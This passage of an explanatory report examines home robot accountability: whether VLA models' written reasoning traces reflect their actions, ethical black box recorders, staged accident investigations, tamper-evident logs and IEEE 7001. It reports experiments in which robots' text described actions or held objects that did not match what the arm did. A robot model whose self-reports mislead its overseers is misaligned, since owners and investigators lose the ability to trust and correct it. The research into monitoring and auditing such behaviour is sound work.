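Whether such an alarm would be useful at home depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts. Figure's Helix 2.5 didn't complete 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Over 100 attempts at that rate, the detector would give about 40 correct alarms and 3 false ones. The robot could then pause and ask for help instead of continuing and possibly ruining the laundry.

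Now suppose the failure is a spill of hot water that happens once in 1,000 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, the same detector would catch 9 of the 10 spills and give about 500 false alarms. Most owners would soon switch the detector off. A maker could make false alarms less annoying by having the robot slow down at each alarm instead of stopping. *VLAConf* (2026) proposes a calibrated estimate of the chance of success, which would let a maker require a higher chance of success near a kettle than near a pile of towels.

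The maker could also save the detector's score in the robot's log. After a spill, an investigator could check whether the score had changed beforehand and whether the robot responded. But a normal score wouldn't show that the movement was safe. These detectors learn from attempts labelled as successes or failures, and in LIBERO the label depends only on whether the robot completed its task. If the robot put every cup in the sink but tipped the kettle on the way, the attempt would probably count as a success.

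## Robots that give their reasons in words

Some robot models now write text, such as "pick up the cup", before they move. Owners are much more likely to read or hear this text than to probe a network's activations, and the models' makers present it as a view into the decision. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested that idea on the same model by changing the text and measuring what the robot did. Their results suggest that a robot's text can influence a movement and still be a poor guide to it.

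### How Gemini Robotics turns a request into steps

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes two models that work together. The reasoning model takes a person's request, makes a plan and checks whether each step has succeeded. The action model is a VLA that turns each step into movement. With the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", the process would go like this:

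1. The reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, with the user's permission, and chooses the clothes.
2. It sends the action model an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The action model divides this into pieces that take a few seconds each, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe".
4. It either carries these out directly or first breaks them down into motions such as "close the gripper".

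The action model writes text and adds it to its own input before it computes a movement. Google DeepMind calls this text a thinking trace. The table shows parts of one from a test in which a humanoid called Apollo packed objects into a white bag.

| Moment | Next step in the trace | Part of the motion description |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a ball | "pick up the yellow tennis ball from the table with your left hand" | "left arm moves forward" |
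| Holding the ball | "put the yellow tennis ball in the white bag with your left hand" | "left hand opens" |
| Reaching for a bottle | "pick up the purple water bottle from the table with your right hand" | "right hand power grasps" |
| After the bottle slips and lands near the left hand | "pick up the purple water bottle from the table with your left hand" | "left arm moves forward" |

Someone standing beside Apollo could use the trace to work out which arm to avoid. Google DeepMind claims that people can predict the robot's next steps from the trace, and that this makes the robot safer and increases trust. The company describes its evidence for these benefits as qualitative.

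On tasks with several steps, the robots made considerably more progress when the action model wrote a reasoning trace than when it didn't. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. This comparison tests only the improvement in performance. It doesn't show whether the arm would have moved differently if the trace had named the other hand.

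In the team's analysis of long tasks, the two models together failed at 22% of subtasks. The plan or instruction was wrong in 9% of subtasks, the system ended the subtask too early or too late in 4%, and the action model didn't manage the movement in 9%. The text might therefore have helped to explain a little over half of the failures. In the rest, the instruction an owner read could have been sensible even though the robot failed at the movement, for example by dropping a jacket.

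Google has since released a newer reasoning model, announced on 30 July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), and a newer action model, announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays an Ars Technica report, the November system still has separate reasoning and action models, runs on cloud servers, and is available only to Google's partners. Google is unlikely to sell robots to consumers soon, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. Most outsiders therefore can't edit the text in these models to see what happens, and researchers have had to use open models for that.

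### What the model writes, and who taught it to

In a language model, *chain-of-thought* is text that the model writes on the way to an answer. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, brought the idea to VLAs. They trained a version of OpenVLA to write six things before each action:

- the task in its own words
- a plan for the whole task
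- the current subtask
- a simple movement, such as "move left"
- the position of the gripper in the camera image
- the names and positions of the objects in view

Each model was tested in 314 trials on a real arm. With a familiar camera angle, ordinary OpenVLA succeeded 44% of the time, and the version that wrote out its reasoning succeeded 66% of the time. With an unfamiliar angle, the rates were 30% and 64%. A version that wrote only about plans and subtasks reached 48% in both settings, so much of the gain came from text about where things were.

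The text made the robot slower because the model had to generate about 350 tokens per step instead of 7. Reusing parts of the text for five steps made it 24% faster, and running a second copy of the model to update the plan in the background made it 40% faster. Neither shortcut lowered the success rate, although the team tested them in only 25 trials. Two years later, XYZ.pl's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reported that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said robots still move slowly because they have to stop and think. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the July reasoning model works out the next step while the robot carries out the current one.

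These shortcuts make a robot's log harder to interpret. The last sentence logged before a spill might describe a movement the arm hadn't started, because it was still following an older sentence. A useful log would link every motor command to the exact text the model used to compute it.

A different problem is that the robot's model learned from explanations that another model wrote after the movements. Zawalski and colleagues started with recordings of people operating the arm remotely, and those people hadn't given any reasons. Software worked out which way the arm had moved, and a Gemini model then wrote a plan and a brief explanation for each step. The explanations may often be right, but nobody checked them with the people who had moved the arm.

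### Text before, alongside or after the movement

A sentence can be related to a movement in three ways, and they support different conclusions about its cause.

**Text written before the movement** can be a cause of it if the model uses the text as input. Gemini's traces and Zawalski and colleagues' chains are examples. But the model also has the camera images, so it may compute the movement from those and ignore the text.

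A model can generate text alongside a movement without using the text to compute the movement. The two may still match almost every time because both come from the same inputs. Such text can be a good warning of what the robot is about to do, but editing it would not change the movement.

An explanation written after a robot moves can't have caused the movement. At best, it accurately summarises a log. If an owner asks "Why did you do that?" and a language model composes a new answer, that answer is also an after-the-fact explanation, even if the robot wrote a plan before moving. Quoting the stored plan would be more reliable.

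Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition of faithfulness requires everything that shapes the action to pass through the text, with nothing going straight from the cameras to the motors. That is probably too strict for a home robot, because a readable sentence rarely contains enough detail to place a gripper. An owner could reasonably accept a weaker standard, under which a robot whose text names the cup as the target should be reaching for the cup because of that text.

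It is easier to check whether the picture, text and action are consistent. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic model to do this and used its scores to train a driving model. They point out that a model could pass every check and still choose its actions by a process the text doesn't describe. *Do What You Say* (2025) focuses on mismatches between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Karnik, Lee and colleagues, in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), describe its method as generating several possible actions and choosing one that follows the plan. The text therefore influences what the robot does, because a different plan could lead to a different choice.

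### Changing the text and watching the arm

The best evidence on household-style tasks comes from DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a short text before each set of ten actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of objects in the model's instruction, in the text it wrote, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated trials per condition on LIBERO's Goal suite, where the robot needs language to choose the task.

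| Instruction | Text the model used | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Its own, with wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Its own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct text, generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The correct text recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points lost to the wrong instruction, and success improved on all ten tasks. The text was therefore one cause of what the arm did. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that the correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The gap was 38 points, and they reported that their prediction had failed. They didn't test the wrong instruction with no text, so part of the recovery may have come from removing misleading text rather than supplying correct text.

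Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Plus, which adds unfamiliar textures, lighting and distracting objects, and they got a very different result. The instruction stayed correct throughout. Each condition used the same 100 rollouts:

| Text the model used | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
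| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. Removing the text did change the gripper command in 18.6% of the sets of actions, but the changes had no clear connection to what the words meant.

The team then compared the text with the gripper's movements in 1,509 rollouts. About 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper moved in the stated direction after 9.0% of these, moved in the opposite direction after 14.9%, and opened or closed by no more than 2 mm after 76.1%. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. The comparison is a little unfair because it covers only the next ten steps, so a gripper still on its way to a cup would count as not moving. The short window doesn't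 explain why the gripper so often moved in the opposite direction.

The choice of tasks accounts for part of the disagreement between the two studies. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier runs, wrong object names in the text lowered scores by 19.3 points on the Goal suite but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three. Weighting those drops by the mix of suites in Karnik and colleagues' 1,509 rollouts would predict a drop of about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues found that changing object names raised scores by 1 point, with an uncertainty range of −5 to +7, so if their 100 rollouts had a similar mix, something else must also differ between the studies. That could be the editing method, because Trinh and colleagues often substituted objects that weren't in the scene.

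Both results are compatible with a model that uses its text mainly to identify the object. Karnik and colleagues note that Trinh and colleagues found the model sensitive to object names but not to spatial words or the order of the text. If the model does use its text this way, an owner who read DeepThinkVLA's text could learn something from the word "kettle" but very little from "release".

Another model followed its text much more closely. *TRAP* (Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gave the model, GraspVLA, text for one task and an instruction for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. So one model may follow its text almost completely while another mostly ignores it, and an owner can't tell the two apart by reading the text.

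### Better text without a better robot

Karnik and colleagues also tried to make the text more accurate. They trained a second model to predict, word by word, whether a text was going to be wrong, and to steer the text towards a better version. An AI judge decided which texts were correct. For DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%.

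The robot's success rate hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. An owner would have had a more accurate description of what the robot was holding, which is useful, but might have wrongly concluded that the robot had become more dependable.

The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that also reasons in text. In one scene, its text mentioned a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. With corrected text, the model planned a path in which the car slowed towards a stop. In the 300 simulated scenes where the original model had strayed furthest from the correct path, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 scenes, the decrease was small and not statistically significant.

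Even in driving, better behaviour doesn't always come with better text. Foutter and colleagues asked an annotator to compare the texts that two Alpamayo models produced in 200 scenes. One of the models had been trained further on driving performance, and it often planned a more accurate path even where its text was only as good as the other model's or worse.

There is more research on language models, also with mixed results. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Emmons and colleagues (2025) in which inserting a wrong step into a model's reasoning led it to a wrong final answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that written reasoning is most trustworthy when a model can't solve the problem without it. A robot arm can often do a familiar chore from the pictures alone, as DeepThinkVLA did with no text, so we have less reason to trust that its text reflects how it chose its actions.

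### What a person can do with the text

Zawalski and colleagues tested whether people can help a robot by correcting its written reasoning. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a comment such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to include the correction, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. Two models that didn't reason in text benefited less from the same kind of help.

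The experiment shows that text can be a good way to correct a robot. It doesn't show that reading the text helped the person understand the problem, since anyone watching could see the arm reach for the wrong tool. But the text added useful information in one failed attempt, when the robot was told to pick up a screwdriver and reached for a hammer that it had labelled as a screwdriver. A person could tell from the label that the robot had misidentified the object, so adjusting its grip wouldn't help.

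Text can also mislead someone who isn't watching. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, DeepThinkVLA's text described the robot as holding a moka pot and about to put it on the stove, but the gripper was empty. An owner reading that in an app from another room would have no reason to doubt it.

These experiments measured what robots did, so they don't show whether the text would lead owners to trust a robot too much. In a fair test, people would watch videos of a robot doing chores, some of which go wrong. One group would see the robot's real text, another would see equally fluent text from a different attempt, and a third would see no text. Everyone would then say what they thought the robot was about to do, whether they would stop it, and how much they trusted it. If the mismatched text raised trust as much as the real text did, people's trust would depend little on whether the text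 was accurate. Google DeepMind's claim about trust needs a test of this kind, because greater trust is an improvement only if the text is accurate.

After the kettle accident, the investigator could start with the robot's text. Suppose the log records that the model used "pick up the cup" to compute the movement that tipped the kettle. She could delete that sentence and recompute the movement with the stored model, camera frames and random noise. If the movement stayed the same, the sentence probably played no part in it, however well it matched the visitor's account. She could also replace "cup" with "kettle". If the computed path turned towards the kettle, the text would have helped to choose the target. She would still have to find out why the path to the cup went through the kettle.

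## The ethical black box and the staged robot accidents

After the kettle accident, an investigator can rerun the robot's decision only if the robot saved the inputs. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor readings and relevant internal states. The recorder makes no ethical judgements, but they chose the name because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy social robots (robots that interact with people) without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* argues that the law should require such a device in every robot.

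How much an investigator can learn from a recorder depends on the robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says a recorder should let an investigator "discover exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. The passage is about robots with an ethical governor, a component that reasons explicitly about whether an action is acceptable. This is realistic for those robots because their internal states are steps in an argument that a person can follow. A VLA's internal states are activations, so an investigator with a complete recording would still face all the difficulties of probing and steering.

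### What the draft standard asks for

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published draft 0.1 of an open standard for the recorder. They want investigators to have a common format they can rely on, and developers to be able to share recorder software between robots and use the data for debugging. They also want a robot to be able to answer an owner who asks, "Why did you just do that?"

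Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The team concedes in a footnote that a robot would break this rule if it read its own recorder to answer questions. A separate app that reads the log could answer the questions instead.

The draft has three types of record. Each has a date, a time, a size and a checksum, which is a short number computed from the contents and used to detect accidental damage.

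| Record | How many | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data (MD) | One | Robot's name and maker, a responsible person's contact details, recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number, operator |
| Data data (DD) | One | Number of stored records, dates and times of the oldest and newest, next position to write | Fields the maker defines |
| Robot data (RD) | Many | Time on the robot's own clock | Commanded and actual motor positions, sensor readings, sound, pictures, text commands and replies, decisions with reasons, Wi-Fi status, fields the maker defines |

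When the storage is full, each new RD record overwrites the oldest. The recorder and the robot may have separate clocks, so storing both times lets an investigator correct for any difference. The draft requires only one operational field, the robot's time, but its sample RD record omits it.

A robot that logged only the time would therefore comply. Robots have different sensors, so the team couldn't reasonably make every field compulsory, but it could have required a robot to log whatever it does sense and command. The field for the robot's version is also optional, and without it an investigator wouldn't know which model to rerun.

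### The kettle accident in this format

The invented log below follows the draft's suggested timing: motor readings every 2 seconds, a picture every 10 seconds, and commands or decisions when they occur. It leaves out dates, sizes, checksums, the robot's own clock and most of the records.

| Record | Recorder time | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD | 15:00:00:000 | `botN Kitchen robot`, `botM Example Robotics` | Name and maker |
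| RD | 15:01:12:400 | `txtC clear the table` | The owner's instruction |
| RD | 15:02:18:700 | `decC 0031:cup on table` | Decision 31, "pick up the cup", with a reason |
| RD | 15:02:20:000 | `camF 01:00307200:…` | Picture: the forearm hides part of the kettle |
| RD | 15:02:22:000 | `actD 007:+0041.00`, `actV 007:+0040.60` | The elbow is 0.4 degrees behind its command |
| RD | 15:02:24:000 | `actD 007:+0068.00`, `actV 007:+0059.30` | The elbow is 8.7 degrees behind |
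| RD | 15:02:25:100 | `txtC stop` | The owner shouts |
| RD | 15:02:30:000 | `camF 01:00307200:…` | Picture: the kettle lies on its side |

This log is much better evidence than a witness's memory. It suggests that the robot was reaching for a cup. The elbow lagged shortly before the owner shouted, which suggests that it met resistance, but a fast movement or a weak motor could also cause a lag.

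A robot running π0.5 receives 100 commands between two of these motor records, and a hand moving at half a metre a second would travel a metre in that time. The log has no picture of the spill itself. It also doesn't show whether a remote operator was in control, because the draft has no field for that. The draft lets makers define some fields themselves, so a maker could add one for who is in control and another for a fingerprint of the model weights. It could also record the motors far more often.

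How faithful the reason in a decision record is also depends on the type of robot. The draft's example is a wheeled robot that turns left because it has detected an obstacle on its right. If the rule that turns the robot also records the reason, the reason is probably faithful. A VLA could only store the text it generated before moving, and the experiments on DeepThinkVLA show that such text may have little to do with the movement.

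### A grandmother on the floor

RoboTIPS, a project of the University of Oxford and the University of the West of England, tested the recorder in staged accidents. Its members always expected investigators to need more than the log. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue that safety comes from an investigation that combines the log with evidence from witnesses and experts, and that nobody should accept a robot's own account without checking it.

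*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known scenario. An elderly woman lives with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls or stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders about, having called nobody. Today her family would depend on the maker's goodwill to find out what happened, and the maker might not have the tools to investigate.

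RoboTIPS ran a pilot in April 2022 in a studio flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, using Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that five men from the laboratory played the injured resident, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing. Because the whole cast was male, the resident, originally a grandmother called Rose, became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot. Two investigators from Oxford, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, who knew nothing about the plot, inspected the robot and the room, read the log and interviewed all five men.

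According to Winfield, the first pair of investigators correctly worked out Pepper's role, although the witnesses weren't always reliable. He kept the details secret because the team planned to stage the accident again. The team repeated it on 15 July 2022 with two new investigators, one a specialist in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. RoboTIPS reported that they were right too and promised a full account in a journal. The project's list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, includes no paper that is clearly that account. Outsiders therefore know that both pairs succeeded, but not which log entries they needed or which questions they couldn't answer from the log.

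Pepper followed a predefined behaviour, so the investigators had a script to reconstruct. No second pair investigated the same accident without the log, so it is hard to tell how much the log helped. A better test would give two teams the same witnesses but only one of them the log.

The original plan was also more demanding. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) wanted a neighbour and a paramedic who weren't roboticists, because people who build robots may describe them differently from ordinary witnesses. Both would have given the investigators written statements.

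A later event, held in Oxford on 21 June 2023, dealt with psychological harm. In the scenario, a girl becomes attached to a robot dog, and a software virus then changes the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators used witnesses and the log to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

### A fall in an exoskeleton

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful published account. The machine isn't a home robot, but the paper reports what the log contained, what was missing and how sure the investigators were.

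In the story, Paul stacks boxes in a warehouse while wearing a powered suit that strengthens his arms. He argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes back to work without waiting for another supervisor. A box falls on his face, and he says the suit stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands. The senior manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

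Volunteers acted this out in February 2024. Apart from the man playing Paul, they knew only their own roles. One of the paper's co-authors played the suit maker's representative. The recorder saved 12 values once a second:

- four readings from muscle sensors on the upper arms
- two decisions about whether to drive the elbows
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow

The muscle readings were missing because of a fault on the day. The two investigators examined the scene and the suit, interviewed everyone, and then read the log.

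The investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power while Paul was lifting a box, because every value in the log dropped to zero when he fell. The team had disconnected the power, but the volunteer wasn't moving a box at the time. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but they also report that a broken recorder could produce all-zero records. The zeros are convincing mainly because they fit Paul's statement that the suit froze. The investigators' remedy was a "heartbeat", a regular log entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

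The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggests that he hadn't, but they had little confidence in this without the muscle readings. Even a complete log might have missed a shove, which can take less than a second and could fall between two readings. Muscle readings also wouldn't show whether Paul meant to push Mike.

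The investigators had trouble understanding the data and asked for a tool that could plot or replay it. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. But they also warned that logs are persuasive and incomplete, so an investigator who reads one first may stop listening to witnesses.

One weakness is that the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the 2020 plan for the assisted-living accident. That plan ruled out project researchers as investigators. Macrae didn't know the exoskeleton scenario in advance, but he had already worked on the idea that the event was testing.

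### What became of the draft

Winfield described draft 0.1 as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. The project's publications list contains no later draft. The Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford says the team presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers at a parliamentary roundtable. IEEE 7001, a broader transparency standard that Winfield also worked on, was completed.

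The team built recorders for small research robots as well as for Pepper and the exoskeleton. RoboTIPS' news up to March 2025 mentions no home robot on sale with one, though a maker may have built a good recorder without announcing it. Home robots do keep logs, as Narayanan's vacuum did, but a private log in the maker's own format doesn't give outsiders what the draft was meant to provide.

A common format also has limits. The team designs the recorder for each type of robot, according to an article from the project published by the World Economic Forum (2022). A vacuum and a humanoid could use the same format and still have few fields in common.

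### How much a home robot would have to store

A humanoid with four cameras, each producing compressed video at 4 megabits a second, would record 2 megabytes a second, or 7.2 gigabytes an hour. If it worked two hours a day, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten weeks.

Motor data take up far less space. For a robot with 75 joint movements, like NEO, saving a commanded and an actual position for each joint 50 times a second, at 4 bytes a value, takes 0.11 GB an hour. Limited storage therefore doesn't justify recording the motors only once every two seconds.

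Saving the policy's activations is a different matter. For a model with 18 layers, 1,000 tokens of input and 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 2 bytes a number, one decision takes

$$18 \times 1{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 = 73{,}728{,}000 \text{ bytes} \approx 74 \text{ MB}$$

At the rate of the π0.7 robots, an hour of work involves between 7,200 and 12,000 decisions.

| What the robot saves | Storage per hour |
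|---|---|
| Motor commands and positions | 0.11 GB |
| One picture per camera every 10 seconds, at the size in the draft's example | 0.44 GB |
| Compressed video from four cameras | 7.2 GB |
| All activations | 531 to 885 GB |

The activations would fill the same drive in less than two hours of work. This estimate excludes the action expert, which runs ten times for each decision.

### Replaying a decision

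Replay avoids this cost, because a computer can calculate the activations again. A decision is the output of a function,

$$a = f_\theta(x, m, \varepsilon)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is the current input, $m$ is anything the model carries over from earlier moments, and $\varepsilon$ is the random noise. If the robot saves everything on the right-hand side, an investigator can recompute $a$ and every activation on the way to it.

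The pictures take up most of the storage. The noise takes up very little, because a random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*, a number of perhaps 8 bytes. The weights of a five-billion-parameter model take up 10 GB at 2 bytes each, but one copy per version is enough.

The robot should save the pictures that the model actually received, because ordinary video compression changes the pixels slightly. If the model shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, with 3 bytes a pixel, four pictures take about 0.6 MB, less than a hundredth of the space for the activations. An hour of pictures takes between 4.3 and 7.2 GB, no more than the video.

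Several things can still break a replay:

- An update has replaced the weights, and nobody kept the old ones.
- The log pairs a picture with joint positions from a different moment.
- The model used earlier frames, a running plan or a generated goal image that the robot didn't save.
- Part of the decision came from a remote server or a human operator.
- The investigator's computer rounds numbers differently from the robot's.

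Rounding is the least obvious of these. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add numbers in different orders, and a network does billions of additions. The effect on a movement is usually tiny. But if a model scores "cup" and "kettle" almost equally, a tiny difference could change which word it chooses. Replaying the decision on the same type of chip with the same software reduces this risk.

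Before selling the robot, a maker could test all this by replaying a few thousand ordinary decisions and checking that the results match the recorded commands.

### Making changes detectable

In aviation, according to Winfield and colleagues, investigators of major accidents may use the information they collect only to improve safety, not to punish people or pursue legal claims. Winfield and Jirotka also want to use the ethical black box to establish who is responsible for an accident. If a home robot's log can be used to decide who pays for a burn, both the owner and the maker may have a reason to change it.

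The draft's checksum wouldn't stop them. It uses a non-cryptographic function, so anyone who edits a record can simply compute a new checksum. The linked fingerprints of a tamper-evident log, known as a *hash chain*, are harder to get around:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is entry $k$, $h_k$ is its fingerprint and $H$ is the fingerprint function. A toy version of $H$ multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. If the starting value is 500 and the entries are three elbow angles, 41, 59 and 60, then 31 × 500 + 41 = 15,541 and the first fingerprint is 541. Someone might later change the second angle from 59 to 41 to hide a sudden movement.

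| Entry | True angle | Fingerprint | Altered angle | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 541 | 41 | 541 |
| 2 | 59 | 830 | 41 | 812 |
| 3 | 60 | 790 | 60 | 232 |

If the robot had already sent 790 to an independent body, the altered log wouldn't match it. If nobody else had a copy, the forger could replace all the later fingerprints, and the log would look intact. If the robot sends a fingerprint only once an hour, a forger may have up to an hour to rewrite the latest entries. In the toy version it's also easy to invent other angles that lead to 790, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

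A recorder that overwrites old entries can still use a chain, as long as it keeps the fingerprint that came just before its oldest remaining entry.

But a hash chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when the robot wrote them. If a faulty sensor reports 59 degrees when the elbow is at 75, the chain preserves the error. It would also have preserved the exoskeleton's zeros without revealing whether the suit or the recorder had failed. The chain also doesn't show that the log is complete, since a maker could decide never to record contact with the forearm. Heartbeats and numbered entries would make gaps visible. Separate sensors would also help, because the draft's recorder receives its data from the robot's controller and would copy the controller's mistakes.

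### Recording a household

A recorder in a home robot would capture arguments, illnesses, children and guests, whereas a cockpit voice recorder captures pilots at work. Many of the people recorded at home would never have agreed to it. Winkle and colleagues expected the log in their assisted-living scenario to include video, voice recordings and data on where in her home an 85-year-old woman was. Those data would explain why nobody came to help her, but they are also what she might least want anyone to see. A burglar, a suspicious spouse or the robot's maker may want the record for reasons unrelated to safety.

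One reply is to keep the recordings only briefly. The robot could store the last ten minutes of video from four cameras, which takes up 1.2 GB, and continuously overwrite it. That would be enough for the kettle accident if someone saved the recording straight away. It might not be enough for the accident with the woman on the floor, because the neighbour could arrive hours later, when the robot, still moving around, had already overwritten the evidence. Motor commands and decisions are less intimate, so the robot could keep them for longer. Thirty days of motor data, at two hours a day, would take up about 6.5 GB.

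Cars offer a model for saving only what matters. Winfield and colleagues describe vehicles as the largest use of black boxes outside aviation, with an IEEE standard for car recorders since 2004. When a car detects a crash, its *event data recorder* typically saves a few seconds of readings such as speed and braking, and it doesn't film the passengers. Privacy is easier to protect in cars because a crash is easy to detect and a few numbers explain much of it. A home robot that tips a kettle may register hardly any force on its arm. If the robot fails to call for help, there is no force to detect, so its recorder would need a trigger such as a person lying still for too long.

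A home robot could use several triggers, including unexpected resistance in a joint, a shout of "stop", or a button that anyone in the room can press. Saving the 30 seconds before and after each trigger would take about 120 MB. Unlike a false alarm from a failure detector, a false trigger wouldn't interrupt the robot. The manufacturer could therefore make the triggers quite sensitive, although each false one would store another minute of family life.

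The robot can encrypt whatever it keeps, so that the maker can't look through it. Someone still has to hold the key. If it's the owner, a guest or carer has no protection from the owner, who could also refuse to unlock the evidence. Splitting the key helps with both problems. Suppose the key is the number 5. The robot picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

$$y = 5 + 3x$$

It gives the point (1, 8) to the owner, (2, 11) to the maker and (3, 14) to an independent trustee. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, 5, where the line crosses the vertical axis. One point alone isn't enough, because a line can be drawn from it to any possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

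With this arrangement, the injured visitor would need the trustee and either the owner or the maker to cooperate. The owner and the maker could also open the recording together without telling her. Requiring all three points would prevent that, but then any one holder could block an investigation. Encryption also doesn't stop an owner from destroying the robot, so the trustee should receive a copy of the encrypted recording soon after a trigger.

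Blurring faces before storage would keep anyone who opens the recording from seeing the visitor's face, but the model received the unblurred pictures, so a replay with the blurred ones might produce a different movement. The robot could keep a blurred copy for ordinary use and lock the originals with the split key, so that people would see her face only if an investigation needed it.

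## IEEE 7001 and the standard for AI system logs

A recorder would help accident investigators, but most owners couldn't read its log. IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, rates a system's transparency separately for each group of people who might need it.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presented the draft standard. Transparency appeared in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more than any other principle, but the guidelines defined it vaguely and in different ways. The drafters wanted transparency to be a property that a designer could specify and an assessor could test. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) set out the final version, which IEEE published in March 2022. The levels below come from the 2021 paper, which shortens the draft's definitions and applies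 them only to robots, so the final wording may differ.

### Five groups and their levels

Under the draft, information counts as transparency only if it is honest, relates to the causes of what the system did, and is meaningful to the person who receives it. The five groups are:

- users
- the general public, including bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

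Different people need to understand a robot in different ways. *Ethical standards in robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019) gives the example of an elderly person, who doesn't need to understand her care robot the way a repair engineer does.

Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. The assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the feature that a level requires. Level 1 describes what a well-designed robot already had in 2021, while some higher levels required techniques that researchers were still developing.

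| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
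| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

In IEEE 7001, a robot at level 4 for investigators also meets levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a maker could offer a simulation instead of a manual.

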